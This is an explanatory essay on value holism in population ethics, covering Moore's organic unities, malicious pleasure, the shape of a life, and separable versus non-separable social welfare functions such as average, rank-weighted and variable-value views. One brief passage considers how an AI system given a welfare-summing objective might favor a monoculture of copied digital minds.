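# Holistic value and advanced AI: can the worth of a future depend on its overall pattern, and could an AI be given that aim?

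## What does it mean for value to depend on the whole?

Value holism is a position in moral philosophy about how the worth of a whole, such as a life, a society or an entire future, relates to the worth of its parts. Suppose a fixed stock of resources can support a million people. It could go to a million exact copies of one excellent life, each scoring 100 for how well it goes, or to a million lives, no two much alike, each scoring 99. The copies have the higher total, 100 million against 99 million, and the higher average, 100 against 99. Equality favors neither future, because everyone within each one is equally well off.

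Some philosophers nonetheless judge the varied future better. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of joint work by William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney, presents a choice of this kind and proposes a theory that favors variety. On this theory, similar lives or experiences add less and less value, up to a limit. The scores already include any benefits of variety to the people who live with it, such as sparing them boredom. So anyone who still prefers the varied future must think that the pattern of the whole matters in addition to how well each life goes.

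### Value, welfare and contribution

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which others. Greaves's *Population axiology* treats it as one component of any plausible ethics, including an ethics that sometimes forbids people to bring about the best outcome. For example, the claim that a world with one fewer toothache is better, other things equal, is axiological, but an axiology alone does not settle whether everyone has a duty to prevent toothaches.

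Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the individual living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts this with other kinds of goodness, such as the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is good but not good for the painting. Welfare can be negative, as it is for someone who will remain in terrible agony, and zero usually marks the point at which a life becomes worth living. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. On any of these views, there is still the problem of how to combine the welfare of many individuals.

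Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, apart from what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that their needs are then satisfied, which may be good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking what is good about each answer, we eventually have no further answer to give, and the last thing we named has intrinsic value.

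Contributory value is the difference a part makes to the value of the whole that contains it. For an extra person, Greaves defines it as the value of the world with her in it, minus the value of a world without her where everyone else fares the same. A part's contribution can differ sharply from its value in itself. For example, Heathwood (2013) notes in *Organic Unities* that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Contributing to a whole is also different from being a means to it, a distinction the philosopher G. E. Moore drew in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903). Under different laws of nature, the same good might exist without the means that now produces it, but it could never exist without one of its parts. Builders can remove the scaffolding from a finished cathedral because it was only a means, but the arches must stay because they are part of the cathedral.

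### Adding up, and ignoring the unaffected

On an additive axiology, the value of a whole is the sum of values assigned to its parts one by one. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the exact form for populations. If the people have welfare w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ),

where f is a fixed rule that turns one person's welfare into a value. With f(w) = w, the result is total utilitarianism, on which two lives at 50 are exactly as good as one life at 100. With f(w) = w − c it is critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds the threshold c. If f rises but flattens out, the result is prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off. Taking the square root of welfare as f, for instance, a rise from 0 to 1 adds a full unit of value, while a rise from 100 to 101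 adds about 0.05.

Additivity is therefore broader than adding up welfare. It allows a great deal of concern for the badly off, as long as f applies to each life independently of the others. Average utilitarianism, on which the value of a population is its average welfare, violates this condition.

An axiology is separable if people unaffected by a choice never change its ranking of the options. In Tarsney and Thomas's notation, X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y. Z is the background population, which consists of everyone whose existence and welfare stay the same either way, such as the dead or distant aliens. Average utilitarianism is not separable. Suppose X is one person at welfare 10 and Y is two people at welfare 9 each. Without Z, average utilitarianism ranks X above Y. If Z is one person at welfare 1, the average is 5.5 with X and about 6.3 with Y, so it ranks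 Y + Z above X + Z. Total utilitarianism favors Y in both cases, because Z adds 1 to each total.

The same cancellation makes every additive axiology separable. But a separable axiology need not be additive, because it may leave some pairs of populations unranked, whereas an additive one ranks every pair by giving each population a number. Tarsney and Thomas set such cases aside because every separable axiology they examine is also additive.

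Another of their examples shows that whether value is additive can determine which option is better. Ten billion people exist, each with welfare 1. One option doubles everyone's welfare to 2, and the other leaves them as they are and creates new people with welfare 1.5. On total utilitarianism, the second option is better if it creates more than about 6.7 billion new people. On average utilitarianism, doubling welfare is better however many people are created, because adding them always leaves the average below 1.5.

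Value holism is the view that how much value a part contributes depends on what else the whole contains, whereas value atomism is the view that it depends only on the part itself. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) applies holism to moments within a life and to lives within a population. He argues that for someone due to die in a year, twenty additional years could be worth more than twenty times as much as one, because twenty years is long enough to raise a family. Looking at each year separately would miss this extra value.

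The word "holism" also has a narrower use. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, splits atomism into two claims: that a thing has the same intrinsic value in every context, and that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Moore accepted the first and denied the second, while the philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies both. Fletcher counts both as holists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* uses the term only for Dancy's position and classes Moore with the atomists. Fletcher's broader use is more convenient for questions about populations, where the issue is whether contributions vary at all, whatever the reason.

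Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity matters where the parts can exist on their own, as physical objects can. A knife has some use without a fork, and a fork without a knife, so we can't choose their separate values to fit the value of the pair. Brown is replying to the objection that additivity rules nothing out, because one could perhaps choose values for the parts that add up to any given value for the whole. Lives, like knives, seem to be things we can value separately. We can ask what a world containing a single life would be worth, and then whether a world with a million such lives is worth a million times as much.

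### Organic unity, non-separability and variety

Three claims often travel together under the name of holism, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

The most general version of the idea is that some wholes are organic unities, meaning that their intrinsic value differs from the sum of the intrinsic values of their parts. Moore warned against assuming that the two are equal. Fletcher gives the example of a man who takes pleasure in believing that someone admires him. The pleasure is worth +5. If the admiration is real, it is also worth +5, but the two together might be worth +20. If the other person is indifferent to him, which is worth 0, the whole might be worth +3. If the other person loathes him, which is worth −5, the whole might be worth −10.

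Heathwood discusses the view that a life whose days get steadily better is better than one whose days get steadily worse, even when the days sum to the same value. Accepting examples like this settles little about populations, because someone who agrees can score each life as a whole, including its shape, and then add the scores across people. This is still total utilitarianism, since value is additive and separable between persons and is holistic only within each life.

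Non-separability is the claim that what one person contributes to a population's value can depend on how others fare. On average utilitarianism, adding a person with welfare 50 improves a population that averages 40 but worsens one that averages 60. The population is then a special sort of organic unity, because only the welfare levels within it affect its value. Non-separability does not require organic unities within lives, since each person's welfare could be a plain sum of pleasures and pains. It also does not imply that variety adds value, since on average utilitarianism the million copies at 100 are still better than the million different lives at 99.

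Valuing variety means holding that different kinds of good can be worth more than repeats of one kind, even when each repeat is just as good for the individual who has it. Applied to lives, this view makes value non-separable. Suppose we could add either a painter's life or a mathematician's, with equal welfare. The painter's would add more value to a world full of mathematicians, and the mathematician's would add more to a world full of painters. A separable axiology has to rank the two additions the same way in both worlds, so it cannot allow for this reversal. But someone may value variety at only one scale, preferring a life of varied days to a life of identical ones while having no view about whether a population should contain varied lives.

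Treating the claims as one makes weak arguments look strong. For those who share the judgement about the admired man, his case is good evidence that the value of a whole is not always the sum of the values of its parts, but it gives no reason to think that the millionth copy of an excellent life is worth less than the first.

### Holism without extra goods

Holism doesn't require valuing anything besides people's lives, such as beauty or the grandeur of a civilisation. Average utilitarianism, for example, is holistic but fits welfarism, the view that welfare is the only value. A population's average depends only on its members' welfare, but average utilitarianism denies that each person's welfare contributes to the value of the whole independently of everyone else's.

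A theory that values variety must depend on a little more than welfare levels, as a short argument from Forethought shows. The argument uses two principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics include. Pareto is the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Anonymity is the principle that outcomes with the same number of individuals at each welfare level are equally good. By Pareto, it is an improvement to raise each of the million different lives from 99 to 100 while leaving the people as unlike one another as before. The improved population has a million individuals at 100, as does the population of copies, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. The copies are therefore better than the varied lives at 99. Average utilitarianism satisfies both principles, so it cannot favor the varied lives here even though it is non-separable.

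Anyone who still prefers the varied lives has to reject a premise. Forethought rejects the assumption that only welfare levels matter, but keeps what it calls the spirit of welfarism, the idea that the value of a world depends only on facts about the beings in it who have welfare. Whether this still counts as caring only about welfare is partly a question of definition. On this approach, something is good only if it is good for somebody, but how much it adds to the world's value also depends on what kind of good it is and how many others already enjoy one like it.

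Holism is a view about how values combine, so it also differs from pluralism, the view that there are several basic goods which do not reduce to one. A pluralist who rejects holism could score a life separately for knowledge, friendship and pleasure and add up the scores. A monist can also be a holist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) classes Moore as a monist at the most basic level, because he thought all good things share a single property of goodness, yet he believed in organic unities. Pluralism and holism can also be combined. The same entry reports the philosopher Ruth Chang's suggestion that extra pleasure might fail to improve a life, with everything else in it unchanged, if it upsets the balance among the life's goods.

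### Minds that someone could copy

No human society has yet faced a choice purely between copies and variety. Forethought observes that when institutions tried to enforce uniformity, they also tended to make people worse off, so concern for welfare and concern for variety both counted against it. Digital minds, meaning minds that run as software, could bring the two concerns into conflict. If such minds are possible and have welfare, a civilisation could search for the design that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and run as many exact copies as its computers allow. Forethought argues that, on almost all existing theories of value, the best possible future would then be a monoculture, made almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience. An AI system might make this choice. Its developers either write down an objective or train one into it from human judgements, and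 both methods rely largely on situations that people have already met, in which nobody could duplicate a life. An objective that sums welfare and one that also counts variety could rank the options in nearly all of those situations the same way. Their rankings would diverge once copying became easy, and a system that still maximised total welfare would fill the available computers with copies, even if none of its designers had considered whether it should.

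## Are there organic unities?

Moore warned in *Principia Ethica* (1903) against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and philosophers still argue about this. A preference for a varied population over a monoculture has a similar form, because it gives the population a value we could not find by valuing each life separately and adding up the results. Moore's own examples are much smaller, so they are easier to test.

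### Moore's principle

Moore's main example, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, is a person who is conscious of a beautiful object. He thinks a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, and he notes many people would say it has none. Consciousness alone can't be worth much either, because we are conscious whenever we are awake, and many of those states are worth almost nothing. Yet consciousness of a beautiful object has great value. If the object alone and consciousness alone are each worth 1, the whole might be worth 50.

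The example is open to doubt, since people usually enjoy looking at beautiful things and their enjoyment might account for some of the extra value. But Moore thought the pattern was common. He thought two bad things could form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness, and things with no value could form a whole with great value. He was less sure whether adding something bad could ever improve a good whole, though he thought it possible.

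Moore thinks the parts of a whole keep the value they have outside it. He compares the opposite view to thinking that each of two stones must itself be two because together they are two. The beautiful object is still worth only 1 when someone is looking at it, and the extra value belongs to the whole that includes the object and the person's awareness of it.

Moore took the word "organic" from followers of Hegel, who used it for wholes whose parts supposedly had no meaning on their own. He thought this idea was self-contradictory, because to say that an arm is part of a body, we must already be able to think of the arm as distinct from the body. He therefore used the word only for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. An organic unity in his sense need not be alive, and its parts need not affect one another. A picture can be an organic unity, for example, even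 though its patches of paint do not affect one another.

Heathwood finds earlier discussions of the idea in the work of the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano, and *Moore in the Middle* (2003) quotes a description of the principle as "a new and striking way of stating a very old truth".

Applying the principle requires a way to find out what a part is worth. Moore's method was to imagine the thing existing by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, agrees with the philosopher Noah Lemos that nothing could pass this test as Moore stated it, because a pleasure, for example, can't exist without somebody to feel it at some time. Lemos proposes that we think about the pleasure alone and ignore everything connected with it, which leaves its surroundings unspecified instead of requiring us to picture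 a pleasure that has none.

### Pleasure at another's suffering

Malicious pleasure is the example philosophers have argued over most. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, uses it against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad. Suppose a victim's pain is worth −20. If the torturer is indifferent, the total is −20, but if he gets enjoyment worth +5, the total rises to −15. So hedonism implies that his enjoyment improves the situation, when most people would say that it makes things worse.

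The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that a whole can defeat the value of one of its parts. He thought it was wrong to say instead that the enjoyment is good but outweighed by something else about the situation. When a bad thing outweighs a good one, the good still counts in full, as the pleasure of a meal does when the bill is more than the meal was worth. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain, and that being pleased is worth +5 by itself. Zimmerman distinguishes three degrees of defeat. If John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth +2, the whole has mitigated the value of the pleasure. If it is worth 0, the whole has nullified that value, and if it is worth −10, inverted it.

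Evil can also be defeated, which is why the idea interests philosophers of religion. As Heathwood explains, if a whole is better because it contains something bad, then even an all-powerful God could not produce that whole without the bad part. A benevolent God might therefore have a reason to allow some evils. Moore's own example of a bad part improving a whole is punishment. He thought that a wrongdoer's suffering, though bad, could combine with his past wickedness to make a whole that is less bad than the wickedness alone.

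### Two ways to reach the same total

Zimmerman works through John's case with invented numbers. If John's being pleased is worth +5 and his being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, then on Moore's view the combination must contribute −15. Moore called this contribution the value "as a whole" and the total of −10 the value "on the whole".

On the conditional reading of organic unities, the whole has no extra value beyond that of its parts. The value of John's pleasure depends on its circumstances, so a pleasure that would be worth +5 in innocent circumstances is worth −10 when its object is somebody's pain. Kant similarly thought happiness good only in a person with a good will. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen name Christine Korsgaard among the philosophers who hold that something can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. In *Are there organic unities?*,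 Dancy (2003) defends the related position that even intrinsic value can change with context.

Adding Mary's pain, at −20, gives the full situation:

| | John is indifferent | Simple addition | Moore's reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's pain | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| John's pleasure | none | +5 | +5 | −10 |
| Extra value of the combination | none | none | −15 | none |
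| Total | −20 | −15 | −30 | −30 |

Both readings give −30, so both imply that John's pleasure makes the situation worse than his indifference would. The two can be made to match for other numbers too, because a defender of the conditional reading can assign to one of the parts whatever value Moore assigns to the combination, and vice versa. Hurka concludes that the choice between the readings has no substantive implications, since any claim made in one vocabulary can be translated into the other. We therefore cannot choose between them by asking which outcomes are better.

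Moore and Hurka disagree about what intrinsic value is. Moore used a strict sense, in which a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on its internal features. Hurka adopts a looser sense, in which it is the share of the world's goodness located in that thing, whatever that share depends on. Pleasure at a friend's success may feel exactly like pleasure at a stranger's pain. If value depends only on internal features, the two pleasures must be equally good, so the badness of malice has to belong to something larger than the pleasure itself.

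The readings also differ over how we should feel about the parts. If John's pleasure is still worth +5, it seems fitting to be slightly glad of it while deploring the whole. Critics have called this "evaluative schizophrenia", and *Intrinsicalism and conditionalism about final value* (Olson 2004) gives it as one of three reasons to prefer the conditional view. The other two are that Moore's approach puts value in the wrong place and that the conditional view is theoretically more economical.

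For malicious pleasure, the conditional reading does seem more natural, because there is nothing about John's enjoyment to be glad of. The case of compassion supports Moore's reading instead. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain, and this is better than if she felt nothing. On the conditional reading, Jane's pain may no longer be bad, yet we would still be sorry that she is in pain, and would relieve it if we could do so without making her callous. Moore's reading explains this easily, since her pain keeps its negative value and the extra value belongs to the compassionate response as a whole.

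Dancy defends variable values by appealing to a link between values and reasons. The difficulty he sees for Moore is clearest when a part has no value of its own but is essential to a valuable whole. We then have a strong reason to keep the part, but on Moore's account the part has no value to ground that reason. A Moorean can answer that the value of the whole grounds it. In an earlier paper, *Two kinds of holism about values*, Brown sides with Moore, arguing that constant values avoid multiplying values needlessly and preserve the connection with reasons that Dancy wants.

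### Doubts about the example

Zimmerman accepts that malicious pleasure is bad but doubts that it is an organic unity. If we have overlooked a part worth −15, the value of John's case is just the sum of the values of its parts. One candidate is Mary's pain, but John could take malicious pleasure in pain he only imagines. Other candidates are John's having an inappropriate emotion and the relation between the pleasure and its object. The philosopher W. D. Ross had already objected that the way the elements of a whole are related is not another element, though Zimmerman thinks this is less clear for states and events than for physical objects.

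Zimmerman's preferred answer is that we should never have given John's pleasure a value of +5. He calls the state of John's being pleased "evaluatively inadequate", meaning that it has too little detail to be good, bad or even neutral. Asking its value without saying what John is pleased about is a little like asking the price of a vehicle without saying whether it is a bicycle or a lorry. The more specific state of John's being pleased at Mary's pain has a value of −10. None of its parts has a value, so there is no sum of their values that could differ from −10.

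Zimmerman withholds a verdict on John's pleasure because it might turn out to be innocent or malicious. Lemos objects that this depends on the pleasure's surroundings, which his method of isolation was supposed to exclude. Zimmerman replies by separating John's being pleased from his being "just pleased", meaning pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Being just pleased might well be good, but it can't be part of malicious pleasure, because malicious pleasure is inappropriate. People who give John's pleasure a value of +5 may have pictured him being just pleased instead of being pleased.

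Lemos also notes that if "John is pleased" has no value, then presumably "Jane is in pain" has none either. Yet it seems right to prefer pleasure to pain before we know anything more about them. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the pleasure for the sake of the more detailed state behind it. If John is pleased, he is pleased to some degree and for some length of time, and on a simple hedonist theory that fuller state is good. This answer is consistent, but to accept it we must believe that nobody has ever preferred pleasure to pain, considered merely as such, for its own sake.

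Adding up the values of a whole's parts can also count the same value twice. Suppose John is sitting and smoking a cigar while he enjoys Mary's pain. This description contains "John is pleased at Mary's pain" as a part, and also "John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting". If each is worth −10, those two parts sum to −20, although sitting made nothing worse. Zimmerman avoids this by counting only basic values, which belong to states that have value but contain no smaller part that has any. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, criticises this way of identifying basic values and offers another, so a full defence of Zimmerman's view needs a better account of which values to count.

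Compassion is a harder case for the sceptic. Zimmerman once treated it the same way as malice but came to think this was a mistake. He now accepts, for the sake of argument, that Jane's pain is bad while her compassion is good. Suppose her pain is worth −50 and her being pained at Mary's pain is worth +10. To make this an ordinary sum, some other part has to be worth +60. Zimmerman suggests that this part is Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, but he admits that he has no argument that it is worth the right amount. There is also reason to doubt the suggestion, since the new part brings in the relation that Moore thought responsible for the extra value. Jane's emotion is appropriate only because of how her pain relates to Mary's.

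Lemos defended organic unities again in *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* (2019), replying to the charges that the principle is incoherent, that it leads to evaluative schizophrenia, and that its supposed examples fail to support it. Zimmerman responded in *Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil* (2019) that the objection from evaluative inadequacy may survive. In 2015 he had claimed only that neither malice nor compassion was a clear case of an organic unity, and he left open whether others existed. This casts doubt on Moore's certainty but falls well short of showing that all value is a sum.

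Zimmerman also wondered whether the answer matters much, because both sides usually agree about how good or bad the wholes are. Two further arguments help show where it does matter.

### When adding up is a real constraint

Some philosophers have thought that organic unities make it impossible to measure value by addition, as we measure length. If two planks are equally long, they stay equally long after we nail identical planks to the end of each. Values seem to behave differently. Suppose that Alf and Beth commit equally bad crimes in separate incidents, and that Beth is punished. Beth's crime together with her punishment is less bad than Alf's crime together with her punishment, because Beth didn't commit Alf's crime.

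The conditional reading could restore the rule by making Beth's crime less bad once she has been punished, but it is hard to see why punishment would have that effect. It is more natural to say that the punishment is less bad when the person punished is guilty, but then the rule still fails. This illustrates a general weakness of the conditional reading, which Lemos has also pointed out. If the parts can change value, we need to say which part changed and by how much, and often there seems to be no principled answer.

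The philosopher Erik Carlson has argued that Moore's principle is nevertheless compatible with additive measurement. Additive measurement requires a scale on which it makes sense to add values, but it does not require every whole to be worth the sum of its parts. A pair of gloves can sell for $30 when nobody would pay more than $5 for either glove alone, and we can still add up prices in dollars. Moore's definition even presupposes that values can be added, since it compares the value of a whole with the sum of the values of its parts. The case of Alf and Beth does rule out treating every combination of two things as an addition of their values.

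Carlson thinks a greater threat to addition is the belief that no amount of a minor good could outweigh a single instance of a much higher one. Suppose that no number of mild pleasures, each worth 1, could match one deep friendship. If the friendship is worth a million, a million and one pleasures add up to more, and the same problem arises for any other finite value. Organic unities do not explain this belief, because it concerns how large a value can be, not how parts combine.

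For Brown, additivity matters only where the parts can exist on their own, and John's being pleased cannot. Just as nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red, nobody can be pleased without being pleased in some particular way, so we never have to choose whether to bring about bare pleasure. Brown argues that the values of such incomplete parts have no practical significance, and that additivity then places no limits on the values that do.

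His demonstration uses the Kantian view that happiness is better than unhappiness for a virtuous person but worse for a vicious one. Suppose we value the four possible situations at 6, 4, 2 and 0, as in the table below. Happiness seems to add 2 for the virtuous person and subtract 2 for the vicious one, so this looks like a clear failure of addition. But we can divide the situations differently. For each one, take the proposition that it does not obtain. Any situation that does obtain makes the propositions about the other three true, and Brown counts these three as its parts. His general formula then gives the following values:

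| Situation | Intended value | Value of its not obtaining | Sum of the three true propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 | −2 + 2 + 4 = 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 | −2 + 0 + 4 = 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 | −2 + 0 + 2 = 0 |

The value of every situation is now the sum of the values of its parts, and the Kantian ranking is unchanged. Nobody would think these odd propositions explain why virtue and happiness go well together. Brown accepts this, because he asks only whether additivity conflicts with the ranking, and it does not. His result helps explain why the argument about malicious pleasure is so hard to settle. The two sides disagree about the value of something that never occurs by itself, and they can adjust that value without changing any judgement about what to do.

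A painting is different because someone could cut it in two and hang each half separately, so we can judge the value of each half without looking at the other. If the painting is good because of the contrast between a dark half and a bright half, neither half has that contrast alone, and their values may add up to far less than the value of the painting. Brown thinks organic unities may be quite common among objects like this.

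### The shape of a life

A very short life could consist of a single day, so the days and years of a life are more like the halves of a painting than like bare pleasure. The claim that a life is worth the sum of its days could therefore turn out to be false.

Suppose two people each live for eight decades. The first person's decades are worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, and the second person's are worth the same amounts in reverse order, so each life sums to 360. The philosopher David Velleman argued that an improving life can be better than a declining one even when the sums are equal. Chappell agrees. He notes that memories of better days can make a hard old age harder, and past struggles can make success more enjoyable, which would change the value of the decades themselves. But he thinks many of us would still prefer the improving life after correcting for these effects, because we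 care about the story of our life as well as how each moment feels.

Chappell also considers a 25-year-old who can either live to 75 for certain or take a gamble with an equal chance of living to 125 and of dying at once. Both options give her an average of 50 more years, so they have the same expected value if all the years are equally good and a life is worth the sum of its years. Chappell thinks she should choose the certain 50 years, and that caution about risk is only part of the reason. The second 50 years would add less to her life than the first, because she could achieve much of what she most wants within the first.

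Heathwood describes how a defender of addition might resist such examples. An upward trend is usually useful because it gives people hope and something to look forward to. Our preference for it may come from a lifetime of experiencing these benefits, and may persist even when we are told to ignore them. Heathwood mentions a similar reply to people who prefer a life of varied days, which is that monotony is boring. Anyone who extended that preference from varied days to varied lives would have to answer this reply too.

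The defender of addition can also cite an experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). The researchers asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water on two occasions. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way and continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of the students found less painful but still unpleasant. The students used a different hand for each trial, and the researchers varied the order. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

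The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat it. While their hands were in the water, the students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. The preference for the long trial depended on its milder ending. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no improvement, 5 did. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

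Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. It violates a rule they call temporal monotonicity, which says that adding even mild pain to the end of a painful episode always makes the episode worse overall. They explain the result by people's tendency to judge past episodes by their most intense and final moments and give little weight to how long they lasted. They also doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the water for the extra 30 seconds if offered a dry towel after the first 60, though they did not test this.

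Chappell suggests rejecting the rule instead. People are usually the best judges of their own experiences, and we often side with someone's considered judgement about a whole episode over their momentary wish for the pain to stop. Most of the students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. The researchers counted this as an error, but Chappell thinks the students probably meant that the episode as a whole was less unpleasant, and were not trying to add up its moments.

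Chappell's reading fits the students' answers about overall discomfort but not some of their other answers. The students tended to say that the short trial had reached a lower temperature, although both had reached the same one. Those who made this error were also more likely to remember the long trial as easier. A holistic judgement can give a gentle ending extra weight, but it doesn't change how cold the trial got. At least some of the students seem to have misremembered the parts, and a choice based on false memories is poor evidence that the whole had a value of its own. Chappell grants that some students made factual errors, but insists that nobody has explained away the preference of the others.

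The same tendency might lie behind the preference for lives that improve. The tendency doesn't require a faulty memory, because Kahneman and colleagues also report an earlier study in which people judged somebody else's discomfort from a list of ratings taken every five minutes. They rated the series 2, 5, 8, 4 as much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort. People who read a description of a life with a happy ending could be making a similar error. However, someone who prefers the improving life in Velleman's comparison doesn't break the rule that the students broke, because that life contains exactly the same decades as the declining one and so adds no suffering.

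## Which social welfare functions cannot be split person by person?

Someone who prefers an improving life to a declining one can still compare populations by adding up the value of each life. Whether to do so is a question about social welfare functions, the rules that turn everyone's welfare into one ranking or score of outcomes. Only separable functions let us ignore unaffected people when comparing outcomes.

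### Functions that add across people

Total utilitarianism gives a population of n people the value

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = n × w̄,

where w̄ is their average welfare.

Prioritarianism instead adds f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ), where f rises but flattens out. If f is the square root, one person at 16 and another at 4 score 4 + 2 = 6, and two people at 9 score 3 + 3 = 6. The equal distribution is then just as good, even though its total welfare is 2 units lower. Negative numbers have no real square root, so a prioritarian needs another rule for lives that are not worth living. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999) describes a function that can count positive welfare at face value and multiply negative welfare by a constant greater than 1. If the constant is 2, it takes a life at 20 to cancel a life at −10.

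Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed threshold c from each person's welfare:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) = n × (w̄ − c).

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference c can make. A parent could spend money on a disabled child, which would leave the parent with welfare 6 and the child with 5. Or the parent could spend it on having a second child, which would leave the parent and the second child at 6 and the first child at 0. The totals are 11 and 12, so total utilitarianism favors having the second child. If c is 2, the scores are 7 and 6, which favors helping the first. Any c above 1 also favors helping the first child, and we can work this out without knowing about anyone outside the family.

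### Functions that depend on everyone

Average utilitarianism gives a population the value

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n = w̄.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) show the difference in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* by adding the ancient mathematician Euclid to Parfit's example. If Euclid's welfare was 4, average welfare is 5 when the parent helps the first child and 4 when the parent has a second. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having a second child becomes better. This reversal can happen only when the options contain different numbers of people. When the numbers are equal, average and total utilitarianism rank the options the same way, because dividing both totals by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

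Rank-weighted views are non-separable even when the number of people is fixed. They list people from worst to best off and give the worse off more weight because of their position in the list:

V = a₁w₍₁₎ + a₂w₍₂₎ + … + aₙw₍ₙ₎, with a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ > 0.

Here w₍₁₎ is the welfare of the worst-off person, w₍₂₎ that of the next worst-off, and so on. Suppose there are three people and the weights are 3, 2 and 1. Two of them will have welfare levels of either 2 and 10 or 5 and 5, and the third person's welfare is the same either way.

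| Third person's welfare | The others get 2 and 10 | The others get 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×0 + 2×2 + 1×10 = 14 | 3×0 + 2×5 + 1×5 = 15 |
| 20 | 3×2 + 2×10 + 1×20 = 46 | 3×5 + 2×5 + 1×20 = 45 |

The equal split is better if the third person is at 0 and worse if the third person is at 20, a reversal that no additive function could produce. Moving from the unequal split to the equal one gives 3 units to one person and takes 5 from another. When the third person is at the bottom, the pair have weights 2 and 1, so the change adds 6 to the weighted total and subtracts 5. When the third person is at the top, the pair have weights 3 and 2, so it adds 9 and subtracts 10. The two splits tie when the third person is at 9.

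The weights can express more or less concern for equality. One family that Blackorby and colleagues describe includes the weights 1 for the best-off person, 3 for the next, 5 for the next and so on, which correspond to the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. At one extreme, all the weights are equal, as in total utilitarianism. Towards the other extreme, the ranking comes to depend only on the worst-off person.

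Subtracting a penalty for inequality from total welfare can also produce rank weights. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a view that takes the average gap in welfare between two members of the population, multiplies it by the number of people, and subtracts some fraction of the result from the total. With three people and a fraction of 3/8, the answer is always half the score from the weights 3, 2 and 1. So for a population of this size, a view based on rank and a view based on gaps between people can be equivalent. They can diverge when the number of people changes.

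One reason to accept rank weights, despite this dependence on others, is that their verdicts don't change when we move the zero of the welfare scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but carry the same information about temperature, and scales of welfare might be similar. If we instead add up the square roots of people's welfare, two people at 1 and 9 tie with two people at 4, since both pairs score 4. But if we move the zero so that every number is 10 higher, the scores are about 7.7 and 7.5, and the unequal pair is better.

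Blackorby and colleagues report that, for a fixed population of at least three, the plain sum is the only separable function that is continuous, impartial and consistent with Pareto and gives the same ranking on every such scale. Rank-weighted functions also give the same ranking on every such scale, because shifting the scale adds the same amount to every score. Anyone who wants to favor the worse off without relying on a special zero point therefore has a reason to give up separability. A prioritarian can reply that zero isn't arbitrary if it marks the point at which a life becomes worth living.

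The philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng explored variable-value views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows:

V = w̄ × g(n).

The multiplier g(n) rises with the number of people but never exceeds some limit. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, it is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three, and 3 for four or more. The view agrees with total utilitarianism for populations of one or two, and with average utilitarianism for four or more. Greaves explains the appeal of this compromise: adding someone with a good life may seem more worthwhile if only ten other people will ever live than if there are already 100 billion.

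Variable-value views are also non-separable. With these multipliers, two people at 6 score 12 and one person at 10 scores 10. But suppose four other people exist either way, all at 10. Adding the one person at 10 gives an average of 10 and a score of 30, while adding the two people at 6 gives an average of about 8.7 and a score of 26. Including the four unaffected people reverses the ranking, although the people we are choosing between have the same welfare as before.

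### The Repugnant Conclusion

Much of the interest in alternatives to total utilitarianism comes from what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The table uses one example from each family to compare 10 billion excellent lives, each with welfare 100, with m lives barely worth living, each with welfare 1.

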